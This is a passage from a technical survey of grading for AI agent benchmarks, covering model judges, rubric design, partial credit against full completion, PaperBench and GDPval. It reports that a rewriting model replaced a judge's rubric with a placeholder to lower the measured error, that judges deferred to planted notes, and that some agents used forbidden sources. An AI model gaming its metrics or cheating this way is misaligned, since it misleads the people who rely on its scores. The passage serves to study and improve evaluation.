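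Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on nearly 100,000 examples of judging, drawn only from runs on which strong judges almost all agreed. The resulting judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, caught 86% of failed runs, up from 60% before training, but it also wrongly rejected 13% of successful runs, up from 1%. Its overall accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, though it reached only 60.2% on the hard set.

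Better rubrics may help more. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task before it sees the run, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the rubric with and without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. Finally, it checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

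The Universal Verifier also judges how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for its work and still fail the task. A judge that gives a single verdict for both may pass the run because the agent worked well.

Rosset and colleagues measured false-pass rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge, compared with 1% to 8% for their own judge, the Universal Verifier. Some of this improvement may come from the underlying model. The Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2, which had the lowest false-pass rate of the 27 judges in OSReward, while WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge usually use GPT-4o and o4-mini. The design clearly matters too, since agreement with human graders rose from almost nothing to a good level over 32 rounds of changes, and the rubric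 accounted for about half of the gain. These results are consistent with the finding that extra screenshots are of little use, because adding screenshots to one long prompt is different from searching them for evidence on a particular criterion.

Rewriting a judge's instructions doesn't always improve its ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) revised the rubric of a judge that rates code quality over six rounds. The judge's agreement with the reference ratings stopped improving, and the only reliable gain came from requiring the parts of its answer to follow a fixed order. Most of the reference ratings came from another model that Wahi had calibrated against engineers, so the result is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people would be.

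In an earlier version of Wahi's system, a second model was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

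### Judges that can inspect the machine

A judge with access to the computer can check the agent's claims directly. *VeriCUA* opens files, queries databases and takes new screenshots after the run ends, rather than accepting the agent's closing message as proof. On OSWorld, its false-pass rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge using the same model. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the rates were 7.7% and 15.4%.

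VeriCUA gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, which these figures count as failures. That automatically lowers the false-pass rate and helps explain why VeriCUA passed slightly fewer of the successful OSWorld runs than the ordinary judge did (71% against 75%). But the figures also treat the official scripts as correct. If the scripts were wrong about 18 of the 28 disputed runs described in the previous section, VeriCUA's real false-pass rate on OSWorld was closer to 5%.

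*AJ-Bench* (2026) also found that judges able to act in the environment consistently beat those that only read the record. Its 516 runs cover search, data and desktop tasks.

When a developer can write a check for each task, reading the machine's state directly still works better than using a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), scripts that read the state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, while a model judge agreed on 95. The judge was right on 92% of individual checklist items, but its small errors added up quickly because a run has to meet every item.

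A judge with access to evidence may not use it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools for running code and querying databases. They then added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict, which always contradicted the judge's earlier one. Across five sets of tasks, the judges reversed up to 40% of their initially correct verdicts after seeing the note.

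In one example, the agent moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run because it was marked incomplete in the note. In between two-thirds and three-quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge similarly checked the run, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges also changed their verdicts more often on runs they had investigated for longer.

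The notes usually did more damage when they claimed failure than when they claimed success, so this weakness is different from leniency, but it bears on how judges treat an agent's own claims. The note still had about half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it inside the transcript as one of the agent's messages. Evaluators can at least keep earlier reviewers' opinions out of the judge's prompt.

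### Defects the judge noticed but the system ignored

A judge's observations help only if the grading system uses them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercially deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

Some defects could have been costly or dangerous. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To grade the agent's reply, a judge has to check the allergy against items the customer ordered several messages earlier. The judge was better at catching problems within a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language.

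The judge had detected many of the defects, however. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its rubric had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The quality gate did not use the rubric scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

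In the extreme case of a gate that passes every conversation, the correction formula divides by zero, so no statistical correction can repair the gate. A more accurate judge would have changed the result only if the developers had also added the missing categories and connected the scores to the gate.

### When a judge is worth using

Human grading is slow and expensive. Annotating OSReward took people about 800 hours, or more than 40 minutes per run. Claude Opus 4.8 can grade the whole set for less than $100, and OS-Shepherd-9B can do it for $1.36. These cost differences matter most in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training exercise needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

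Judges can also grade tasks that have no simple check, and old recordings whose original environment no longer exists. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that automatic checking is difficult on the live web because sites change so often. A judge that reads the page can handle a new layout that would break a script.

Some disagreements between judges and scripts also come from errors in the script. On OSWorld, 88% of the errors that Sun and colleagues attributed to judges were runs that the judge passed and the official script failed. The previous section described several OSWorld runs that the script graded incorrectly, so the judges' real false-pass rate there is probably lower than the comparison suggests.

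A judge that accepts many failed runs can still estimate an average success rate better than the official scripts do. In the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a precision of 73.7% and a recall of 71.2%. More than a quarter of the runs it accepted were failures, but it also rejected successful runs, so it accepted almost as many runs as had succeeded. The scripts accepted only about two-thirds as many. WebJudge's success rates differed from the experts' by 5.9 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the scripts. However, a developer who used WebJudge's verdicts to choose training data would still include the failed runs it accepted.

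## HarveyAI-Lab and TheAgentCompany: partial credit against full completion

Even when a grader marks every criterion correctly, the benchmark has to combine the marks into a score. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the agent has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its expected partial-credit score is 80%, but its chance of completing the task by meeting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%.

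In many tasks the criteria aren't independent, because each step needs the one before. An agent can't submit an expense claim until it has found the receipts. If the agent has an 80% chance of completing each step it reaches, and stops at its first failure, the expected partial-credit score is

(0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) / 10 = 35.7%

The all-pass score is still 10.7%. If the ten criteria instead always passed or failed together, both scores would be 80%. If every run missed exactly two criteria, the partial-credit score would be 80% and the all-pass score would be zero. Calculating either score from the other therefore requires knowing how the failures are distributed.

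Longer rubrics widen the gap between partial credit and full completion. The table assumes that the criteria are independent and equally weighted. Its longer rubric has 57 criteria, the median per task that *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports for HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All-pass score, 10 criteria | All-pass score, 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.0003% |
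| 90% | 34.9% | 0.25% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 56.4% |

On the longer rubric, an agent can improve from 80% to 90% on each criterion while its all-pass score barely changes. A few more percentage points on each criterion then raise the all-pass score steeply. An all-pass score can therefore jump suddenly even when ability improves gradually.

### Three scoring rules applied to the same runs

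Harvey, a company that makes AI agents for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent receives a short instruction and a folder of documents, including eight important contracts. It must find the clauses that take effect when the company changes owner, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

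The rubric for this memo has 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents. One criterion requires the memo to identify a licence that stops being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to calculate the total financial exposure. The task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57 criteria.

TheAgentCompany has 175 workplace tasks set in a simulated software company. Scripts grade them with 541 checks, or about three per task.

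In July 2026, Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored runs from these two benchmarks and the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the only three in their collection with several separate results per task. They didn't rerun any agents, so all the differences within each row of the table come from the scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Agents | All-pass | Partial credit | 50% threshold | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
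| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 1.1% |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 0% |

On HarveyAI-Lab, runs that met at least 80% but not all of their criteria were almost 50 times as common as runs that met them all. Krsteski and colleagues warn that all-pass scoring hides this kind of progress.

The τ²-bench row shows the opposite problem. Its tasks have only one or two checks on average, and the scores are consistent with almost every failed run meeting exactly one of two checks. Half credit for 18.5% of the runs adds 9.25 points to the 80% that passed, which gives the reported partial-credit score. A 50% threshold then counts nearly all the failed runs as passes, so the resulting 98.5% mostly reflects how few checks there are.

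The HarveyAI-Lab runs used five older models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one run per task. Newer models do much better. In Grupen and colleagues' *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the best all-pass score, 7.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 14.2% in July, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon at 27.1% in November. The three sets of results used different software and judges, so they don't form an exact trend.

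The criteria aren't independent. Fable 5 met 93.6% of them and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3%. If each task had 57 independent criteria, the models would have met every criterion on about 2% and 12% of tasks, but the actual figures were 14% and 27%. Failures evidently cluster in some of the tasks, and tasks with shorter rubrics are also easier to complete.

### Whether the rule changes the ranking

Krsteski and colleagues rescored agent runs and found that the agents ranked in nearly the same order under all-pass and partial-credit scoring. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.975 for HarveyAI-Lab, 0.986 for TheAgentCompany and 1.000 for τ²-bench, where 1 means the same order. They caution that these figures come from a few agents and may not hold generally.

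The HarveyAI-Lab correlation of 0.975 is especially weak evidence. The benchmark's all-pass ranking is based on fewer than ten successes in at most 5,000 runs. With five agents, the correlation is 0.975 when two tie on one score and the rankings otherwise agree. The five models also differ greatly in ability, so almost any reasonable score would rank them similarly.

Partial credit and full completion can rank closely matched models differently. In *ClawForge*, Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks involving calendars, email, files and task boards. Many tasks begin with work that is half done or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on strict accuracy, the study's all-pass score, with 45.3%, but fifth on partial credit, with 78.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first on partial credit, with 82.4%, but fourth on strict accuracy, with 40.6%. Across all seven models,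 the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1. The strict scores span less than ten points, so some of the reordering is probably noise, but a reader choosing the highest-scoring model would still pick a different one under each score.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), an October 2026 benchmark of simulated banking work, shows such a reversal. Rupawalla ran four models eight times on each of 25 single-turn tasks. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean reward, which includes partial credit, than Claude Opus 5.5 (51.3% to 43.8%), but Opus had a higher rate of full passes (42.0% to 38.5%).

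| Model | Runs with zero reward | Runs with partial reward | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 28 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 4 | 84 |

A run scores zero if the agent makes the wrong main decision or doesn't carry out the required actions. The runs in the middle column therefore did the essential work but missed something smaller, and they earned about 91% of the credit on average. Gemini did the essential work in 105 runs and Opus in 88, but Opus more often completed all the work. A bank might prefer Gemini if it checks and finishes the agent's work, or Opus if it wants no corrections.

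The data don't establish either lead. The 95% intervals for mean reward overlap heavily (36% to 66% for Gemini and 28% to 60% for Opus), and those for full passes overlap just as much. With only 25 tasks, replacing a few could have changed the order.

The exact formula for partial credit may matter less than the choice between partial credit and all-pass. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, recalculated its ranking using 11 other ways to combine the same components, such as a plain average or the lowest component. The top three agents stayed the same every time, and no agent moved more than two places.

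### The case for partial credit

The main argument for partial credit is that it separates near misses from early failures, as in Anthropic's refund example. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, adopted it for this reason. The original OSWorld graded each task pass or fail, which was tolerable when a typical task took a person two minutes, but the median task in the new version takes 1.6 hours.

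Partial credit also measures progress when many models have an all-pass score of zero. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of HarveyAI-Lab, 13 of the 28 models did not complete a single task. The share of criteria met, unlike the all-pass score, can still rank those 13 models and show a developer whether the next version is better.

Harvey rejects partial credit because a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". A missing risk could change the price of the deal or emerge after it closes. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests open-ended legal research, also uses all-pass grading. Harvey's argument is strong if the client will rely on the report as it stands, but weaker if a lawyer will review it, since adding two risks to a good draft may take much less time than writing the report. Harvey expects lawyers to delegate work to agents and review it. It also says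 the benchmark should show where agents can do "all, some, or none of a task", but an all-pass score alone can't distinguish "some" from "none".

All-pass scores are also very sensitive to grading errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect memo graded on 57 criteria passes only 56% of the time, though its partial-credit score still averages 99%. A single impossible criterion makes every agent fail the task. Harvey removed 17 impossible criteria from the private set of 120 tasks that Vals AI uses. If each was in a different task, no agent could have scored above 86% before the correction.

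In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026), Dong, Zhan and Hu tested whether partial credit also ranks agents more finely, as might be expected because it keeps more information from each run. They rescored published runs from five benchmarks that measure a quantity, such as a contest score or how much faster a program became. Each task had a reference level, such as the median human contestant's result. They then counted the statistically distinct tiers each scoring method produced among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

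| Benchmark | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3 | 3 | Not available |
| MLE-bench | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary partial credit separated models into more tiers on one benchmark, the same number on three and fewer on one. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems. Partial credit below the reference can separate only runs that fall short of it, and the leading models had very few such runs. Extra credit for beating the reference separated those models.

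How a benchmark averages its scores also matters. SWE-fficiency's official score already gives credit for the size of each speedup, but it uses a harmonic mean, which gives the worst tasks the most influence. Under that score, all seven models were in one tier.

These results are good evidence that partial credit doesn't automatically improve a ranking. They don't settle the question for benchmarks like HarveyAI-Lab, where almost every run fails and there are far more failed runs that partial credit could distinguish. Dong, Zhan and Hu note that their design doesn't fit work graded with rubrics, because such work has no single quantity to measure.

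### When a partial-credit figure misleads

The simplest mistake is to call a partial-credit score a success rate. The best agent in OSWorld 2.0's main results earned 54.8% partial credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which also reports results on OSWorld 2.0, calls the two measures "Partial Accuracy" and "Binary Accuracy". It defines both clearly, but a reader who sees only "accuracy" could easily mistake one for the other.

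Some benchmarks don't define a pass or a fail, so they have no success rate to report. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) draws tasks from 18 benchmarks, 11 of which define a pass or a fail, and doesn't invent a pass mark for the other seven. This seems right, since the choice of cutoff would determine how successful the agents appeared to be.

Easy criteria can also dominate the average. In one ClawForge task, the agent has to finish preparing a software release in Berlin. Four of the requirements are to keep an existing task on the board, avoid duplicating it, create or update a handoff file, and add a missing meeting to the calendar. An agent that does nothing meets the first two, so it would score 50% if these were the only checks and had equal weights.

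Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the do-nothing agent's score, which would let readers see how much credit an agent can get without doing any work. Benchmark developers could also rescale results so that this agent scores zero. If doing nothing earns 50%, a score of 80% would then become 60%.

Partial credit is most misleading when one unmet criterion makes the rest of the work useless. Another ClawForge task asks the agent to replace an outdated step in a release plan. If the agent adds the new step but leaves the old one, the team has two conflicting instructions, and if it only removes the old one, the team has no instruction for that step. Both runs did part of the task, but the plan may be no better than before. Lai and colleagues fail both under the strict score.

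Benchmarks can instead make some criteria mandatory, as Bank-World does. In one task, Gemini distributed the correct total of $40,000 in all eight runs but gave the three recipients the wrong amounts. A rubric could still reasonably award points for the total and for the correct asset values. Across all the single-turn runs, agents reached the right main decision in 574 runs but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of those. Without the mandatory criteria, many of those 173 runs could have earned substantial credit for unfinished work.

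Mandatory criteria can be too harsh for other kinds of work. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, considered giving a score of zero whenever a critical item was missing. Under that rule, an agent that had added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place would have received no credit for its progress. PPT-Eval therefore gives critical items heavy weight, but missing one doesn't cancel all other credit. This makes sense for slides, where a person can move the circle in a few seconds, whereas a mistaken payment is much harder to undo.

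Work that meets every criterion can still be bad. For example, a legal memo can contain everything on the rubric and also cite a case that doesn't exist. In a later version of its legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero for any material hallucination (a significant invented claim).

### Publishing both figures

OSWorld 2.0 uses the share of completed tasks as its main score and reports partial credit beside it. Its 108 tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. The grader applies these to the final state of the computer, so agents can complete a task in different ways. Human reviewers and AI agents checked that the checkpoints represented real progress and looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a checkpoint that tested only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route.

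ClawForge likewise reports strict accuracy and partial credit for each model, overall and by task type. In both benchmarks, some models have almost the same partial-credit score but quite different completion rates.

| Tasks | Model | Partial credit | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, all tasks | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, all tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| ClawForge, repairing faulty work | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.6% | 13.0% |
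| ClawForge, repairing faulty work | o3 | 67.6% | 33.7% |

The difference on OSWorld 2.0 is only about six tasks, so it could be chance. The difference on ClawForge is much larger. On those tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex made as much measured progress as o3 but finished the repair less than half as often.

Comparing the partial-credit and completion columns can also change how a result is interpreted. OSWorld 2.0 concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial credit rather than the number of completed tasks. But Claude Opus 4.8, which used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit (an 11% relative gain) and 7.6 points higher on completion (a 58% relative gain). Because the models differ, the comparison can't show how much of either gain came from the extra computation.

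Even two averages don't show how the incomplete runs were distributed. In OSWorld 2.0's analysis of agent behaviour, 19% of GPT-5.5's runs scored zero, compared with 31% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 more often made partial progress, while Opus more often either finished the task or scored zero. Bank-World's counts of zero, partial and full runs show this kind of difference with only one more number per model.

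## PaperBench and GDPval: rubrics and comparisons for open-ended work

Some work has no stored answer or final database state for a script to check. Two researchers can replicate the same experiment with very different code, and two good sales presentations may have almost no sentences in common. OpenAI's PaperBench grades such work against hundreds of small pass-or-fail criteria, while in GDPval, also from OpenAI, experts compare it with a professional's work.

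### How PaperBench scores a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and asks them to reproduce the experiments without using the original code. The agent must also write a script that runs all of its code. The benchmark then runs this script on a fresh machine, so that the grader can tell results the code produced from results the agent typed in.

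Each paper's rubric is a tree. The root stands for the whole replication, and the branches below it stand for the paper's main contributions. These divide further until they reach leaves, which are criteria narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The agent never sees the 20 rubrics, which have 8,316 leaves in total.

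A code leaf passes if the source code appears to implement some part of the paper correctly. An execution leaf passes if the script carried out a step, such as training a model. A result leaf passes if the output agrees with one of the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues note that a rubric could consist of result leaves alone, since replication means matching the results. They included code and execution leaves to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

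The grader marks each leaf 0 or 1. Every node above the leaves then gets the weighted average of its children's scores:

s = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The score at the root is the replication score. The designers weighted each node by its importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty.

### A high score without a result

In an invented example, a paper reports that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 81% to 86%. The agent writes code that looks right, but the script crashes while loading the images.

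| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Kind | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method (2) | Code implements the new training formula | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Training method (2) | Code selects training images as described | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Main comparison (3) | Code trains and tests both classifiers | Code | 2 | 1 |
| Main comparison (3) | Script trains and tests both classifiers | Execution | 2 | 0 |
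| Main comparison (3) | New method is about five points more accurate | Result | 1 | 0 |

The first branch scores 1 and the second scores 2/5, or 0.4. The root therefore scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.4)/5 = 64%, although the agent has not trained any classifiers.

The same submission can get almost any score if the designers change the weights.

| Weighting | Score |
|---|---|
| Only code leaves count | 100% |
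| As in the table above | 64% |
| Result leaf weighs 6 instead of 1 | 52% |
| Result leaf weighs 6 and its branch weighs 8 instead of 3 | 36% |
| Only the result leaf counts | 0% |

Multiplying the result leaf's weight by six lowers the score by only 12 points, because a leaf cannot count for more than the branch it belongs to. A result's share of the total score is the product of its shares at each level of the tree, which here is 3/5 × 1/5, or 12%, under the original weights.

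### Where the points came from

PaperBench's real scores followed a similar pattern.

| Replication by | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Best human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

If the weights were about the same for every paper, o1's row implies that code leaves carried between 51% and 56% of the total weight. At least 22 of o1's 24.4 points would then have come from code the judge had read but not seen working. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, very little time for experiments of this kind.

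The human row shows that experts also scored low on matching results, so low scores there don't mean the rubric was broken. The participants had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, yet the best of three attempts at each paper matched less than a tenth of the results after 48 hours of work. On the same three papers, the participants scored 41.4% overall and o1 scored 26.6%.

A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, drops the execution and result leaves. o1 scored 43.4% on it. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, and Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication. Other researchers have used it as their main test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, evaluates agents on a small subset of Code-Dev, so its scores can't be compared with those from the full benchmark.

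Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. The three separate columns are much more informative for that purpose than the overall score. An agent that writes half the code and one that carries a few experiments through to the right result could both score 25%, but they would have different implications for automated AI research.

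The scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. When the software let it stop at any time, o1 scored 13.2%. Its score rose to 24.4% when the software made it work for the full 12 hours and told it to proceed one step at a time. The same changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%. A low score from one setup is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

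### How well the judge agreed with people

Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours in early trials, so PaperBench uses a model judge. For each leaf of the rubric, the judge receives the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared its verdict on every leaf with their own.

PaperBench reports F1 for its automated graders, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.83 at a cost of about $66 per paper. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830. An expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

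| Kind of leaf | F1 for o3-mini | F1 for random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Execution | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Result | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The judge was least reliable on code leaves, where agents earned nearly all their points. This is understandable, since judging whether unfamiliar code is correct is harder than comparing a number in a log with one in a paper.

Overall, the judge disagreed with the human grader on about one leaf in six. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but errors from a consistent tendency to accept plausible code do not, and an F1 score can't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The test also covered only five papers, and Starace and colleagues left testing with submissions written to fool the judge for later work.

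### Loose wording

A rubric can be lenient even when the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose an agent has to summarise the invented paper about image classifiers. A summary that says accuracy fell would meet the criterion "addresses the method's effect on accuracy", but not the criterion "states that accuracy rose from 81% to 86%". The first criterion only requires the summary to mention the topic. If eight of ten equally weighted criteria were this loose, an agent could earn 80% by mentioning every topic, even if it got every number wrong.

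PaperBench has criteria of both types. For a paper on predicting which examples a model will forget, one execution leaf requires the script to run an evaluation and record the scores, whatever they are. A result leaf for the same paper requires that removing one component of the method lowers the average score in every setup. This is stricter, but it specifies only the direction of the change, so a drop of 0.1 points is enough to pass. Some slack is reasonable because honest replications differ slightly from run to run, and a criterion that required the exact published figure would fail many of them.

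Errors outside the rubric, such as the invented case in the legal memo mentioned earlier, don't lower the score unless the designers provide for them. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chat assistants, gives an example from an older checklist for a translation into Chinese. The checklist required the reply to contain only the translation and to write the numbers in Chinese, but a mistranslation could meet both requirements. *TRUEBench* adds that the reply must be in Chinese and must not add, remove or change any meaning, and it passes a reply only if it meets every item.

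FrontierCode 2.0, the coding benchmark described earlier, includes what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which check requirements that the instructions leave unstated. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. Such a criterion is fair only if a competent developer could infer the requirement from the instructions and the code; otherwise it is another hidden test for an unmentioned detail.

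Some misconduct needs a rule outside the rubric. Starace and colleagues scored ten of their 646 runs as zero because the agent had used forbidden sources such as the original code. Epoch AI explains that FrontierCode 1.1 also gives zero for unfair internet use but allows ordinary browsing.

Designers can find loose criteria before release by testing the grader on deliberately bad work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) did this for 100 programming tasks with weighted criteria and mandatory blockers. The reference solution had to score 100%, and both the untouched code and a change with no effect had to score zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify other patches correctly, including lazy ones and ones designed to trick it. These checks catch criteria that give credit just because something is present, but only if someone thinks of the right lazy patch to test. The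 best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%, but on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

### When the rubric or the judge changes

An evaluator has to keep the model fixed to measure the effect of a revised grader. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this after correcting a benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. The corrections affected about 14% of the tasks, so on net, more than half of those must have changed from failures to passes. Comparing GPT-4's old score with a newer model's score on the corrected version would have overstated the newer model's improvement by eight points.

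FrontierCode's revision doesn't allow such a comparison, because it changed both the tasks and the criteria. The model SWE-2 ranked third of eight on version 1.1, with 50.0%, and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. Grading the old patches with criteria written to the new standard would show how much of that fall came from the criteria.

A new judge can have the same effect as a new rubric. Starace and colleagues expect PaperBench scores to become more reliable as judges improve, but changing the judge also makes old and new scores harder to compare. Suppose an agent meets 20% of the weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 15% of met ones. The agent scores 29%. A year later, the developer tests an agent that meets 30% of the criteria, using a better judge that wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 10% of met ones. The new agent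 scores 30.5%, only 1.5 points higher, although it meets ten percentage points more of the criteria. If the new judge also graded the old submission, it would give 22%, and the measured improvement would be 8.5 points.

The same applies to cheaper ways of using a rubric. Starace and colleagues tried merging all criteria below the third level of a tree and having the judge give each merged group a score between 0 and 1. This cut the cost to a tenth and gave a similar score on one submission, but it worked badly on others. A developer who tracks PaperBench scores across models should therefore publish the judge, the rubric version and the set of papers with each score, and regrade at least one old submission whenever any of them changes.

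### GDPval's comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and might produce a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck.

The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the others by models, and ranked the pieces. They could sometimes still guess the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A first review took 109 minutes on average.

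This method needs no rubric, so it can penalise an error that nobody anticipated. But each expert still decides privately how much weight to give a wrong number compared with an ugly slide. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 mainly to check its formatting raised its win rate by five points. A reader interested in reasoning ability would probably want a measure less sensitive to layout.

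A comparison is also relative, so a loss doesn't mean that the work was unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts preferred GPT-5's work. In the rest, nearly half, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Similarly, a win doesn't prove that the work was good, because the professional's version may have been poor.

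### Counting ties as successes

GDPval's best-known figure is that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work was as good as or better than the professional's, which counts ties as successes. The table shows what the figure would mean with different invented shares of ties.

| Share of ties | Wins only | Ties count half | Wins plus ties | Wins plus ties for an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 50% |
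| 10% | 37.6% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 37.6% | 47.6% | 60% |

If a model and a professional are equally good and tie 20% of the time, each wins 40%, so each "wins or ties" 60%. When ties count as successes, a score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the two are equal, and a model can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. If each tie counts as half a win, a score of 50% again means they are equal.

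Counting ties as wins makes sense for an employer who only wants to know whether the work needs redoing. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved when a professional tries a model once, reviews the output and redoes the task if the model's version is worse. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but with reviewing and redoing included, the process was only 1.12 times as fast. That estimate uses a win rate of 39%. At 29%, their formula gives a speedup of about 1.01, so if counting ties differently lowered the win rate by ten points, nearly all of the time saved could disappear.

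### The automated grader

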